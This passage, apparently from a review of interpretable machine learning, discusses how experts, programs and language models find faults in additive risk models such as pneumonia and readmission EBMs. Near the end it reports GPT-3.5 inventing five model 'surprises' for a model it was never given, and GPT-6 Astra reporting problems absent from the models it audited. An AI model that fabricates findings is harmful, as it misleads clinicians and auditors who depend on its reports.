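The 2015 pneumonia model has 56 terms, so an expert who spends 30 seconds on each plot can check it in about half an hour. This method stops working when a model has thousands of inputs, when its inputs interact so strongly that no single curve describes an input's effect, or when its curves are too jagged to compare with medical knowledge.

### A model with 4,456 terms

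Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. They trained it on 195,901 patients and tested it on 100,823 from the following year. The model had 3,956 inputs, including test results, drug doses, earlier hospital stays and summaries of doctors' notes. It had 4,456 terms, and the extra 500 are presumably pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.783, the same as that of LogitBoost, a black-box model. Reading the plots for all the terms would take 37 hours at 30 seconds each.

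Caruana and colleagues instead looked at the six terms that added most to the predicted risk for each of three patients. The first patient had a 93% predicted chance of returning. Four of the top six terms were overlapping counts of the patient's hospital stays (40 ever, 19 in the past year, 10 in six months and 4 in three). The other two were large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug. The second patient had nearly the same predicted risk, but all six terms were drugs, most of them used in cancer treatment.

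This is a good way to explain a prediction, but it covers little of the model. The first patient's six terms add up to 1.49 in log-odds, while going from the overall return rate of 8.91% to the patient's predicted 93% takes about 4.95. About 70% of the increase therefore comes from terms that Caruana and colleagues did not show. They acknowledge that six terms don't fully explain a prediction, and estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for a given patient.

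The method is also poorly suited to finding faults like the asthma one. The list starts with whatever raises risk most, so a condition that wrongly lowers risk appears at the bottom, and a reader would have to check both ends. The reader can also find the fault only if one of the chosen patients has the condition. If 1% of patients have it, the chance that at least one of three does is about 3%.

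### Why sorting by importance buries rare faults

For large models, Caruana and colleagues recommend sorting the plots by importance, since a few terms usually matter a great deal and most matter very little. They suggest three measures: how much the AUC drops without the term, how well the term predicts alone, and the largest contribution it makes for any patient. They found that a combination works well. Zhang and colleagues describe another common measure, the average distance of a curve from its mean. For a centred curve this is

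Iⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ |fⱼ(xᵢⱼ)|

If a share q of patients has some condition and the curve changes by d from "no" to "yes", the formula gives 2q(1 − q)|d|. The table applies the formula to three made-up inputs.

| Input | Share of patients | Step in log-odds | Average contribution | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common illness, wrongly protective | 10% | −0.22 | 0.040 | 0.20 |
| A rare illness, wrongly protective | 0.1% | −2 | 0.004 | 2.0 |
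| A harmless trait | 50% | +0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

The rare illness is by far the most dangerous of the three. The model cuts those patients' odds by 86%, and there would be about 196 of them in the training data. Yet the illness ranks last by average contribution, well below a trait that hardly affects anyone, and its effect on the AUC would also be tiny. Sorting by largest contribution puts it first, but also ranks flukes highly, such as a drug that only three patients took. Dividing each contribution by the width of its uncertainty band should remove many of those flukes.

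Ranking inputs by importance does help reveal some oddities. Visit counts are among the strongest predictors in the readmission model, so Caruana and colleagues examined them and noticed that 100 to 200 outpatient visits in a year lower the predicted risk. Many of these patients see a doctor regularly because they come in once or twice a week for dialysis. A similar pattern in the plot for a rarely used drug would probably go unnoticed.

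Dropping minor inputs can make a model's predictions worse for small groups. On census data, Chang and colleagues found that the greedy EBM, which relies on a few strong inputs, had a loss 5% higher than the ordinary EBM's overall but 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

A better plan is to have programs scan the plots and people read only the suspicious ones. For example, a program can list every diagnosis that lowers predicted risk. On the pneumonia model, that list would have included asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain. Programs can also run the tests for spikes, jumps and humps on every curve. If a test flagged 5% of 3,956 inputs by chance, an expert could look through the roughly 200 false alarms in under two hours.

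### Pairs of inputs

When two inputs interact, the reader needs a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the amount added to the log-odds. A model with p inputs has p(p − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 1,035 for the pneumonia data and 7.8 million for the readmission data. Nobody can look at millions of heat maps. The EBM selects the pairs that help most, but this is another ranking by importance and can miss the same kinds of faults.

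The pneumonia model's heat map for age and cancer shows how much a pair of inputs can change what a single-input curve implies. The age curve rises by 0.62 between ages 50 and 86. The heat map spans about 0.7, and its values fall with age for patients with cancer. If most of that fall came between 50 and 86, it would cancel the rise and leave these patients' predicted risk roughly level, but a reader who saw only the age curve would expect their odds to nearly double. Blood urea nitrogen appears in at least three of the model's ten pairs (with breathing rate, glucose and sodium), so its curve is also incomplete.

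### One model, several sets of curves

Pairs also make the single-input curves ambiguous. For example, a model might predict x₁·x₂ from two independent yes/no inputs, each equally often 0 and 1, so the prediction is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. There are at least two ways to draw this model with a constant of 0.25. The single-input curves can both be flat, or they can each rise from −0.25 to +0.25.

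| x₁ | x₂ | Prediction | Pair term with flat curves | Pair term with rising curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.75 | +0.25 |

Both versions make the same predictions, but a reader of one would conclude that neither input matters alone, while a reader of the other would conclude that each raises the risk. Centring the terms doesn't resolve this disagreement, because every term in both versions already averages zero.

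Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, settle it with a convention from statistics. The functional ANOVA gives the single-input curves everything they can explain and leaves the pair term only the rest. In practice, every row and every column of the pair term must average zero:

Σₐ w(a, b) · f₁₂(a, b) = 0 for every b, and Σ_b w(a, b) · f₁₂(a, b) = 0 for every a

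Here a and b are values of the two inputs, and w(a, b) is the share of cases that have both. EBM software applies this rule when it purifies pair terms. The algorithm subtracts each row's average from the row and adds it to the first input's curve, then does the same with the columns and the second input's curve. It repeats these steps until all the averages are zero.

In the version with flat curves, the rows for x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 average −0.25 and +0.25. Moving those averages into the curve for x₁ leaves 0 and 0 in the first row and −0.5 and +0.5 in the second. The columns now average −0.25 and +0.25, and moving those averages into the other input's curve gives the version with rising curves. So under the convention, each input has an effect of its own.

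The changes can be large in real models. On California house prices, boosted trees with two cuts each produced a heat map of latitude and longitude in which the most expensive property lay in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed the error. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, many of XGBoost's unpurified single-input effects had the opposite sign to those in ordinary additive models. The purified effects agreed with those models much better.

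An EBM needs less correction because it fits the single-input curves before the pairs. In a model of deaths in MIMIC-III, purification barely changed the EBM's age curve but clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, which appears in many pairs.

The convention makes the curves unique only for a given population, because the weights w come from the data. If x₂ were 1 in 10% of cases instead of half, the purified curve for x₁ would rise by 0.1 instead of 0.5, even though the model would be the same. A hospital that purified a model using its own patients could therefore get different curves from the developer's. Lengerich and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the weights and found that the choice sometimes changed the curves dramatically, so anyone who publishes a plot should state which population it describes. Purification also provides no way to choose between correlated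 inputs that could each explain the same effect.

### Splitting the data where the curves disagree

A black-box model has no separate terms for pairs of inputs that can be inspected. Its partial dependence plots can hide opposite effects that cancel out. ICE curves, which draw one line per case, show that the effects differ but not why. The lines might also differ just by chance. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* proposes checking this with a line-up, in which a viewer tries to pick out the real plot from among plots of models without interactions.

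Regional effect plots go further and look for the input responsible. The method in *REPID* (2022) starts with the ICE curves for one input, each shifted to average zero. It then tries every way of splitting the cases in two by the value of some other input. For each split, it measures how far the curves lie from the average curve of their own group:

R = Σ_g Σ_{i in g} Σₖ [cᵢ(vₖ) − c̄_g(vₖ)]²

where cᵢ is the shifted curve of case i, c̄_g is the average curve in group g, and vₖ are the points on the horizontal axis. The program keeps the split with the lowest R and repeats the search within each group, until further splits bring little improvement. If a model predicts x₁·x₂ and x₂ is either −1 or +1, splitting on x₂ brings R to zero. The flat average becomes two plots, with a rising line in one and a falling line in the other.

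*REPID* handles one input at a time, so each input can end up with its own set of groups. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes GADGET, which finds one set of groups for several inputs and also works with ALE and SHAP. On bicycle-hire data, GADGET split a random forest's predictions once, into working days and other days, and removed 88% of the disagreement. Demand peaks at rush hour and dips around midday on working days, and the pattern is reversed on other days.

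The second GADGET example is closer to fault-finding. It uses a model trained to reproduce the COMPAS risk category of 3,373 defendants. On average, predicted risk differed only slightly by ethnicity and gender. GADGET split the defendants at about age 32 and then by number of earlier crimes. The differences were larger among older defendants with many earlier crimes and younger ones with few, so the overall plot understated a possible bias.

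GADGET's splits are not always right. In a simulation with five true groups, GADGET applied to an XGBoost model found a median of five groups with partial dependence and seven with ALE. With SHAP it found only two, unless it recalculated the SHAP values after each split. When inputs were correlated, it also split on some that played no part in any interaction. Herbinger and colleagues therefore first test the inputs by shuffling the outcomes and refitting the model many times. They keep only the inputs whose curves differ more in the original model than in the refitted ones.

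Regional plots still detect large groups more easily than small ones. If a share q of cases have a different slope from the rest, their contribution to R is proportional to q(1 − q), so it is 25 times smaller for a group of 1% than for an even split. The experiments also required at least 40 cases per group. Four groups for each of 3,956 inputs would mean 15,824 plots, which would take 132 hours to read. The method is best kept for a few inputs whose ICE curves cross, and for groups that someone already has reason to worry about.

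### Simple hills instead of jagged curves

Even a model with few terms is hard to check if every curve zigzags. Koike found an EBM's curves for the *Titanic* data too irregular to follow, and argues in *BAM* that experts can't check such curves and heat maps against what they know, even if they can see the whole model. But that EBM was trained on only 712 passengers, and trees are bound to pick up noise in a dataset that small.

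Work by Lengerich and colleagues gives the complaint some independent support. They found that purified curves were often rougher than the originals, because the roughness had been hidden in the pair terms. Their early results suggested that smoothing such curves often does no harm and sometimes slightly improves predictions.

The program chooses the two inputs for each of *BAM*'s hills and valleys during training. Each hill has the form

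f = a · exp(−½ [h₁²/s₁² + h₂²/s₂²])

where a is the height (negative for a valley), h₁ and h₂ are distances from the centre along two axes that can be rotated, and s₁ and s₂ are widths. Each width can differ on the two sides of the centre, so a hill can be steep on one side and gentle on the other.

A version for the *Titanic* has three components. The first raises the predicted chance of survival for women in first class, the second lowers it for adults in third class, and the third raises it for women travelling without siblings or a spouse. Anyone can check these against the history of the sinking. But sex and class each appear in two components, so a reader has to combine components to get the full effect of either.

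Koike concludes that such a model can perform as well as standard additive models and nearly as well as those that include pairs of inputs. The table gives the main results for a version with 15 components, with prediction error (lower is better) in the first three rows and AUC in the rest.

| Dataset | Linear or logistic regression | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | *BAM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
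| California housing | 0.728 | 0.550 | 0.462 | 0.589 |
| Bicycle hire | 141.9 | 99.8 | 49.4 | 66.0 |
| Wine quality | 0.755 | 0.698 | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| *Titanic* | 0.855 | 0.857 | 0.865 | 0.869 |
| Census income | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.912 |
| Diabetes | 0.825 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

*BAM* easily beats the EBM without pairs on bicycle hire, where interactions are strong. But every component of *BAM* can use two inputs, so the EBM with pairs is a fairer comparison. *BAM*'s error is 27% higher than that model's on housing and 34% higher on bicycles. On the census and diabetes data, *BAM* does about as well as plain logistic regression, which is even simpler. Its lead on the *Titanic* data is far smaller than the variation between test splits. The simpler shapes therefore reduce accuracy, except where there was little for any of the models to gain.

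For finding faults, the limit of 15 components matters more than the loss of accuracy. A hill could be narrow enough to fit the dip at an average filled in for missing values, but training places hills where they reduce error most, so it is unlikely to put one there. *BAM* would suit someone who wants a summary of a model and also uses an EBM to look for faults.

### How much accuracy additivity costs

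Curves for single inputs can describe a model completely only if the model has no interactions. Chang and colleagues found that this restriction lowered AUC on MIMIC-II. An EBM without pairs had an AUC of 0.834, compared with 0.847 for boosted trees with up to three levels of cuts and 0.860 for a random forest.

Across their ten datasets, the EBM averaged 0.866 and the forest 0.855. This somewhat overstates the EBM's advantage, because nearly two thirds of its lead comes from COMPAS, where the forest did very badly. Still, the forest was ahead on only two datasets, so large losses from additivity seem to be the exception.

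Pair terms recover much of what is lost. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, compared models with and without them:

| Dataset | EBM without pairs | EBM with pairs | XGBoost | Neural additive experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II (AUC) | 0.835 | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.847 |
| MIMIC-III (AUC) | 0.809 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| California housing (error) | 0.559 | 0.492 | 0.443 | 0.451 |

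On the hospital data, an EBM with pairs performs as well as XGBoost. On house prices it closes a little over half the gap, and the rest may come from interactions among three or more inputs, which a two-dimensional heat map can't show.

The model in the last column is a compromise that keeps one plot per input. It learns several alternative curves for each input, and a gate mixes them according to the patient's other inputs. Each plot then shows a band between the highest and lowest curves instead of a single line. In one simulation, an input's effect was a wave that turned upside down depending on a second input. An ordinary additive network's plot was nearly a straight line, while the new model's plot showed both waves. A penalty pulls the alternative curves together, and the model becomes purely additive as the penalty grows.

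A wide band is a sign that the input interacts with another input, but it doesn't show which one. Xiong and colleagues offer a way to isolate the effect of a particular pair of inputs, but the analyst still has to decide which pairs to examine.

### Pixels and words

Some inputs are not worth plotting on their own. A program can plot the effect of one pixel's brightness in a chest X-ray, but that pixel might fall on a rib in one image and on the lung in the next. Its brightness matters in comparison with its neighbours. For example, a model might detect an edge by responding when two neighbouring pixels differ. If each pixel is black or white equally often, independently of the other, then whatever value the first has, the second differs from it half the time. The functional ANOVA therefore gives both pixels flat curves and puts the whole effect in the pair term. An image of 224 by 224 pixels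 has 1.3 billion pairs of pixels, and recognising a collapsed lung takes far more than two pixels at a time.

Words are slightly better, since the axis can be the number of times a word appears in a doctor's notes. But "pneumonia" counts the same in "signs of pneumonia" and "no signs of pneumonia".

The hospital models avoid the problem by using inputs that already have a meaning. The pneumonia data include yes/no findings from the X-ray, such as fluid around the lung, and the readmission data include summaries of the notes. Effect plots work normally on these inputs, but they can't show whether a person or program misread the X-ray.

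### Plots for tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, which now lead the accuracy rankings for tabular data, have ordinary inputs but no stored curves. The user supplies the training table together with the new cases, and the network returns predictions in one pass, without fitting. Every altered record in a partial dependence plot needs a prediction, and a standard program makes the network process the whole training table again for each point on the curve.

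Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, avoid this by putting all the altered records into one batch. With 1,000 training cases, 100 cases to plot and 50 points on the curve, this cuts the number of comparisons between cases from roughly 55 million to 6 million. The same batching speeds up ICE and ALE plots. Refitting these models also takes little compute, since a developer can delete a column or a group of patients from the table and run the network again.

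Adding irrelevant inputs can distort a large model's plots of the relevant ones. *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses partial dependence curves to test what happens when irrelevant columns are added to a table. The two models tested, TabPFN v2 and TabDPT, responded about ten times more strongly to relevant inputs than to irrelevant ones. But on simulated data, TabDPT's response to the relevant inputs weakened as the number of irrelevant columns grew, while TabPFN v2's stayed stable. A flat curve from TabDPT might therefore mean only that the table has too many irrelevant columns.

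Other new models produce explanations along with their predictions. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) presents one that outputs each input's SHAP share directly, in 0.06 seconds compared with 610 seconds for a standard method. This speed makes SHAP dependence plots practical for many more cases, though the shares are still approximations.

*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses a foundation model to find training cases similar to each new case, then fits a straight-line model that includes a correction for those cases. Averaged over 386 tests, this method was 1.1 percentage points behind the foundation model. Each prediction is a sum that a reader can check. But the slopes change from case to case, so no single curve describes an input, and the sum doesn't show how the inputs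 affected the choice of similar cases.

A more promising use of these models for fault-finding is to choose the pairs of inputs for an EBM. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) probes TabPFN for the interactions that recur across the most cases and adds them to the EBM as terms. People can still read and edit the resulting model. Among six models ranked on a collection of small regression datasets, with 1 the best possible rank, TabPFN had an average rank of 1.63, the EBM with four such terms 2.26, and XGBoost 3.30.

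The method can also find interactions among three inputs, which the EBM's own search can't. But Jia and colleagues tested it only on datasets with fewer than ten inputs. Such datasets have at most 36 pairs of inputs, so a person could read every heat map in 18 minutes.

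## How well people and language models read the plots

A reader who has time to look at every plot may still miss a fault in one. Few researchers have measured how often people notice these faults. In the two studies that come closest, readers missed most of them.

### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues interviewed six data scientists about problems they ran into at work, then built six such problems into an exercise. The exercise used American census data from 1994 and a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For one problem, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as software might do when ages are missing. The age curve then had a spike at 38, much like the dip at the average P/F ratio in the intensive-care data.

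Eleven data scientists explored the data and a finished model. Six used an EBM's plots, and five used SHAP plots of a boosted-tree model that was about as accurate.

| Planted problem | Participants who found it |
|---|---|
| Ages replaced with the average | 4 of 11 |
| One job category entered under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included as two separate inputs | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
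| Data from 1994 used for a model of today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few misclassified cases to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

A reader could spot the first four on the plots, and participants scored 11 out of 44 on those, or 25%. The last two required general caution more than reading curves. The scoring was also generous, because Kaur and colleagues asked about each affected input by name and gave credit for any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more testing. Readers who aren't directed to the age plot would presumably do worse. With only 11 participants, though, the true rate for the spike could be from about 15% to 65%.

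The participants rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One saw the spike at 38 and could not explain it, but decided that it "makes sense". Another ran a separate test on the average ages, got the same answer as the SHAP plot, and concluded "All's good!" That test used the same altered ages, so it could not have exposed the problem.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, using the same data and models, and asked what the axes meant. For the score axis of the single-input plots, 1.9% described it accurately and 7.5% partly accurately. Another 43% more or less repeated the label, and 47.6% got it wrong, often mistaking the score for the model's prediction. Some may have made little effort, since the researchers had already discarded 56 of 253 responses as gibberish or copied text. Despite these misreadings, about two thirds of the 197 rated the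 model as ready for deployment.

About half of the respondents saw summary plots with scrambled input names, which made the least important inputs look the most important. These respondents had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they rated it no less ready to deploy. People who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model. Respondents who saw EBM plots read them more accurately and with less effort than those who saw SHAP plots.

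### Later studies of people

Controlled studies of people reading effect plots are still rare, and very few ask readers to find faults. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) did so in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* They trained an EBM to predict bicycle hire from too little data, which gave it some implausible curves, such as one on which strong wind raised demand. Forty-two people from ordinary business jobs practised on 16 cases in which they could see the plots and the true answers. In eight later questions, they had to pick, from six options, the range of an input where the model was badly wrong.

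They picked correctly 33% of the time, and guessing would give 17%. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the share k that they knew satisfies

k + (1 − k)/6 = 0.33

which gives k = 0.20. This was after the researchers had told them that the model was imperfect. Their own predictions of demand were still about 18% closer to the truth than the model's. But everyone in the study had the plots, so the improvement could have come from the practice cases or from common sense about cycling. Half of the participants could also put questions to a chatbot, and they found the faulty range 34% of the time, against 31% for those with a page of written guidance. That difference is well within chance.

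*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann et al., 2020) concluded that doctors can interpret the curves correctly and feel confident doing so, although this depends on how complex the curves are. But reading a curve correctly is a different skill from noticing that it is wrong. For example, the participant who accepted the spike at 38 read the plot correctly but did not notice the error.

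In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) had 57 people rate the mental effort of reading 144 unlabelled curves. The number of peaks and valleys explained 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings, which suggests that the jagged curves of an EBM take more effort to read. The study excluded 26 of its 83 recruits because they didn't get full marks on five questions about line graphs.

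Heat maps are even harder to read. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a test in which 25 people answered questions about how the hour of the day affects bicycle hire. They got 34% right with a main curve and heat maps, and 54% right with separate curves for different conditions. The 13 who called themselves advanced or expert got 31% right with the heat maps, no better than everyone else. The researchers did not vary the order of the two formats, so practice may account for some of the gap.

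### Why published cases give no detection rate

Somebody noticed something odd in the asthma step, the oxygen dip and the creatinine hump, and published it. Faults that nobody noticed don't get published, so a collection of such cases can't show what share of faults readers catch. Missed faults are found mostly by luck, as when the spike detector flagged a heart-rate spike that its developers had overlooked. False alarms are also hard to count. The blood-pressure dips that Chang and colleagues attributed to treatment may be a false alarm, since two of them reappeared in simulated data that contained no sharp threshold.

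The published faults were harder to find than they seem in hindsight. For example, the dip at a P/F ratio of 323.6 is hard to miss once a reader knows that 323.6 is the average of the recorded ratios.

The missing number matters whenever a review finds nothing. Suppose half of all models contain one serious fault, and reviewers never raise a false alarm. If they catch 36% of the faults, the rate for the spike at 38, the chance that a model still has a fault after a clean review is

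(0.5 × 0.64) / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5) = 0.39

If they catch 95%, it is about 5%. A hospital would treat those two results very differently.

Measuring the rate would take an experiment along these lines:

1. Start with real patients' inputs, but generate the outcomes from a known, smooth risk model. Real outcomes would bring in natural faults that nobody has catalogued.
2. Plant an artefact of known size in some copies of the data, for instance by filling blanks with the average or lowering the death rate above some threshold. Leave the other copies clean.
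3. Fit an EBM to each copy and give the plots to doctors for an ordinary review, without saying that anything is planted or which inputs to look at.
4. Record how often they find artefacts of each size, and how many problems they report in the clean models.

The experiment could be fairly small. If 20 doctors each read ten models with a planted fault of the same size, that would give 200 readings. Readings by the same doctor tend to resemble each other, and with a correlation of 0.1 the 200 readings would provide as much information as 200/(1 + 9 × 0.1) = 105 independent ones. That is enough to estimate a detection rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points. However, at 30 seconds a plot, each doctor would need nearly five hours to read ten models the size of the 2015 pneumonia model, plus time for any models without a planted fault. The time required may be why nobody seems to have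 published such a study with human readers. Showing each doctor only some of a model's plots would shorten the task.

### Turning curves into text

A large model can have thousands of plots, which is a reason to have a language model read them. *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkToEBM, a free program for doing this. An EBM's curve consists of flat steps, so a list of ranges and heights describes it exactly. In one version of the pneumonia model, the list for age starts at −0.467 for ages 18 to 50.5 and ends at 0.503 for ages 88.5 to 106. The program adds to the list the limits of the uncertainty band for each range.

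It sends the language model one such list, with a description of the data and the meaning of the vertical axis. It asks first for the general pattern, then for any surprising regions and their possible causes, and then for a summary of at most seven sentences. After doing this for every curve, it puts all the summaries into a new request and asks about the risk model as a whole. The curves had to be sent separately because the pneumonia model came to 43,592 tokens (words or pieces of words), and GPT-4 could then take in only about 32,000 at once. The longest single curve needed 2,345.

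Bordt and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2023 on curves from several datasets. The results are now mainly of historical interest.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the height of a curve at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also classed 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling when they were not. Bordt and colleagues call most of these "honest mistakes", because the curves nearly fit the description. The mistakes still matter for finding faults, since a small reversal may be what the reader needs to know about.

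The conversion to text can also hide faults. The lists don't include the number of patients in each range, so a language model can't tell when a stretch of the curve has no patients in it, as was the case for normal heart rates. And the program simplifies complicated curves by removing small irregularities, some of which could be artefacts.

### GPT-4's surprises in the pneumonia model

In a companion paper, *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the pneumonia data. They asked GPT-4 for the most surprising effects in the model, and it listed those of heart rate, systolic blood pressure, albumin (a blood protein), immature white blood cells, creatinine and sodium.

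For creatinine, GPT-4 wrote that predicted risk falls above about 5 mg/dL, and suggested that either few patients had such high levels or those patients received more aggressive care. A clinician rated this answer as accurate and potentially useful. The blood-pressure answer looks like a false alarm. GPT-4 called the drop in risk at higher pressures counterintuitive because high pressure is unhealthy, but in acute pneumonia the danger sign is low pressure. For albumin, GPT-4 reported that risk rises up to a level of about 2.1. Lengerich and colleagues could not tell whether this referred to the missing values recorded as zero, a jump at 1.5, or the gradual rise after that jump.

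A longer list in the supplement describes surprises in 13 inputs, all of them measurements or age, so asthma is on neither list. With that many surprises, some are bound to be right. The instructions told GPT-4 that it was "very important" to alert the user to surprises, and there was no comparison with a model without faults to show how many it would report when there was nothing to find.

GPT-4 also misread the vertical axis the way many of the data scientists did. When asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old, it converted the height of the age curve, 0.29, directly into a probability and answered 57.2%. Lengerich and colleagues call this correct, but the 0.29 should first be added to the baseline log-odds. With the overall death rate of 10.86% as the baseline, the log-odds are −2.105 + 0.29 = −1.815, and the risk is about 14%.

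Despite its title, the paper doesn't show or test a repaired model.

### Recall or reasoning?

The pneumonia data have never been public, but the asthma story has been in print since 2015, and current language models have almost certainly trained on it. If one of them explained the asthma step as an effect of treatment, it might only be repeating its training data. Lengerich and colleagues illustrate the risk. They asked GPT-3.5 for the surprises in a pneumonia model without giving it one, and it invented five, with ranges and explanations, including that smokers die less often. GPT-4, given the same request, responded that it had no graphs to interpret.

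Creatinine is a fairer test of GPT-4 than asthma because the preprint that described the creatinine reversal appeared in 2022, and GPT-4's output gave September 2021 as the end of its training data. If that is right, the model can't have copied the finding from the preprint. It could have taken the explanation about aggressive care from the asthma case, but human experts also apply known explanations to new curves.

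A more direct check is to alter the curve and see whether the answer changes. Bordt and colleagues swapped "male" and "female" in a model of survival on the *Titanic*. GPT-4 reported that being male raised the chance of survival, and added that this was counterintuitive. GPT-4 also followed the altered curves in a well-known dataset about irises. These are only two examples, and neither paper reports testing asthma this way. A language model that relies on memory might still call asthma protective when the graph is flipped.

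Made-up inputs rule out recall more firmly. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained neural networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted relationships on invented laboratory values with no medical meaning, then asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write a simple formula that reproduced each network. Astra, which could run calculations on the network, recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one and reported no false ones in 21 runs with nothing planted. This is good evidence that a current language model can work out what a risk model computes. It doesn't test whether Astra can judge which relationships are medically absurd, because the effect of an invented laboratory value can't contradict medical knowledge.

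### A blinded test with planted flaws

No published study seems to have tested a current language model on finished effect plots, some with planted faults and some without. The closest is another study by Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*. They trained eight models on patients from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies, each with one flaw: a group of patients with too low a risk, a risk factor with its direction reversed, or an implausible step. GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 models three times. It could ask for a prediction for any patient it made up, so in effect it could draw its own plots.

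It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, including all 18 runs on flawed EBMs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so each model counts as one result. That gives 23 successes in 24, with a confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate.

Astra did much worse on false alarms. It listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models, so a report from it was almost no evidence that a model was flawed. EBMs drew the most reports, about 22 per run, because their curves are made of steps. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small steps, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model.

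The order of the list helped a little. The planted flaw came first in 68 of the 69 successful runs. But the list for a clean model also has a first item, and in 11 of the 24 clean-model runs, that item was not in the model. Liu and Yang suggest having a program check every reported problem before a person reads the list.

They also checked whether the unexpected relationships that Astra found in the clean models held in patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% of the 601 relationships held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. Among relationships that passed a screen on the training data, 33% held, about the same as for a simple statistical scan (30%).

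A script written to look for the three kinds of flaw found all 24. Astra's instructions named the same three kinds, so neither result shows what happens with a fault that nobody has thought of. The flaws were also large. Every planted step and every underestimated group was off by a full point of log-odds. Astra missed only the smallest reversal, in which a risk factor lowered the log-odds by about 0.29 when it should have raised them. The asthma step in the pneumonia model is smaller than that, at 0.22.
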